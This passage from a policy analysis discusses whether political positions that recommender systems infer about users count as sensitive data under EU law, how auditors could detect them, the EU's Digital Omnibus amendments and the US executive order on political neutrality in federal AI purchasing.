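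The DSA requires very large platforms, including X, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Regulators can enforce this without deciding whether a position is political, because the rule covers profiling of any kind. But users have to choose that version, and the rule doesn't require the platform to delete the embeddings of those who do.

### The regulators' dilemma

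Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that either decision creates a problem for regulators. If learned positions count as data on political opinions, many ordinary AI systems may be breaking the law. If they don't count, a platform could legally use methods like Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's to find the political direction, read out every user's position and target people by their politics.

The advertising bans would not close this gap because they rely on the same definition of sensitive data. The gap is narrower for political ads than Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest, since targeting would still require explicit consent. It would be wider for commercial ads and post ranking, where only the GDPR's general rules would protect users.

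Proxies, which are unprotected attributes that correlate with political views, are difficult to regulate. Suppose 90 percent of a newspaper's online readers are left-wing. If platforms may freely target those readers, they can reach left-wing users without mentioning politics. If regulators forbid any processing that correlates with users' politics, they may also forbid recommending the newspaper to people who like similar ones.

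### Replies to the dilemma

A platform could reply that a coordinate nobody has interpreted reveals nothing, because the 256 numbers in a user's embedding have no labels and nobody can tell from them how the user votes without outside information. On this view, the data do not "actually allow" political opinions to be revealed until someone finds the direction that corresponds to them. Ordinary recommenders would stay lawful, and Article 9 would apply to a platform only when it started to read out users' positions along that direction.

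The distinction is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the Lithuanian case, where the published names also revealed nothing until someone made a deduction. A platform can reply that any reader could make that deduction, whereas interpreting an embedding takes statistical work and thousands of users with known politics. But large platforms have the staff to do this work, and their own records show who follows which politicians.

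A list showing that someone follows ten members of parliament from the Rassemblement National reveals more about their politics, and more easily, than an embedding of 256 unlabelled numbers. If protection depends on how easily a political position can be inferred, the platform may be processing political data before it trains any recommender, and the obscurity of the embedding is no defence.

The opposing view is that the law depends on what someone can infer, regardless of intent, and the 2023 ruling directly supports this. Faverjon and colleagues see a possible gap in regulation where a machine learns political orientation without engineers specifying it. In the EU, the ruling seems to have closed that gap as far as intent is concerned. It is still unsettled how accurate the inference must be and how much effort it may take to draw it from the data.

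A drawback of this reading is its breadth, since almost any detailed record of behaviour allows some political inference. On Reddit, even membership of a gaming community could indicate a person's political leaning. A music service or an online shop might then need explicit consent for its recommendations, and people who see such requests everywhere may simply click "agree". Regulators could limit the burden by concentrating on systems that infer politics accurately, but they would first have to measure that accuracy.

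Applying Article 9 only after someone has found the political direction in a model would be easier for companies, but it would reward them for not looking. A platform that investigated its own recommender would take on legal duties that a less careful competitor avoided.

### Political labels for an audit

To check whether a recommender has learned its users' politics, an auditor has to know the politics of at least some of them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used estimated political positions for 8,249 accounts. A platform that used the same method would have to create a file of users' political opinions to find out whether its recommender had already inferred them. Removing the political direction from the model to comply with the law requires the same political labels.

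A platform could ask users to volunteer their political positions for an audit, but a few hundred people would be too few for a simple search for a political direction in the model. Even if the labels were random, the best direction in a 256-dimensional space would have a correlation of about √(256/(n − 1)) with the labels of *n* people. That is about 0.18 for 8,249 people but 0.61 for 682, the number of volunteers who donated recommendations. Auditors could reduce the problem by penalising large weights and testing the direction on people not used to find it, but several thousand volunteers would still be better, and large platforms could probably recruit that many.

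The volunteers' consent does not cover other users, yet a platform that knows the direction *w* can calculate the position of any user, including those who refused to take part. An outside auditor could keep the volunteers' answers secret, but the platform would still need *w* to delete the direction, and could also use it to calculate users' positions. Strict limits on who may use *w*, and for what, would matter as much as consent.

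The EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, proposed extending this permission to organisations that use such systems and to other kinds of AI. According to Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities wanted to limit it to cases where the risk from bias was serious enough. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, restored the strict necessity test in its negotiating position.

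Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But the permission covers detecting bias, and a recommender can encode everyone's politics while treating both sides equally. A platform that only wants to know what its embeddings encode may therefore not be able to rely on it.

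### Proposals to amend the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate package, the Digital Omnibus, that would amend the GDPR itself. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Commission wanted to establish that data are not necessarily personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. That could have put some embeddings stored without names outside the GDPR, depending on who held them.

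The Commission also proposed a new exception, Article 9(2)(k). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes it as covering sensitive data that appear incidentally in AI training. The exception would suit a language model whose training text happens to mention people's party membership, but it fits a recommender less well, because a recommender creates the political data by inferring it.

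Governments disagreed about both ideas. In comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. By March 2026, a draft compromise had dropped the new definition of personal data. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed this change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The member states agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and allows sensitive data in AI training with new safeguards. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), companies could also train AI on personal data without consent if they had a "legitimate interest", though people could object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

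The Council can't start final negotiations until the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl reported that one was expected in February 2027. On 7 December, however, the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's negotiations had paused because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was split. For now, Article 9 and the two rulings apply unchanged.

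### Political neutrality in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law that protects political opinions in this way. Its main federal rule on politics in AI concerns whether a model leans politically, not what it encodes about people's politics. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful and to show "ideological neutrality".

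Under the order, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them. Here "encode" means building a slant into what the model writes. This emphasis on intent is the opposite of the CJEU's approach. An unintended lean caused by imbalanced training text would not obviously violate this sentence. But the order also describes the required models as neutral and nonpartisan tools, which could rule out an unintended lean too.

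The government has applied the order through purchasing contracts. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to include the two principles in contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Agencies request documents such as the vendor's usage policy and a model card, which summarises how a developer built and tested a model. Agencies also need a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor has not complied, the order lets the agency charge the vendor for shutting the system down.

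Vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its specifications or its test results. The order tells agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. Without the weights, an agency can't train a probe or delete a political direction, so it has to judge neutrality from documents and outputs. The result could depend on which test the agency chooses, since the two tests Aldahoul and colleagues used ranked the same models differently.
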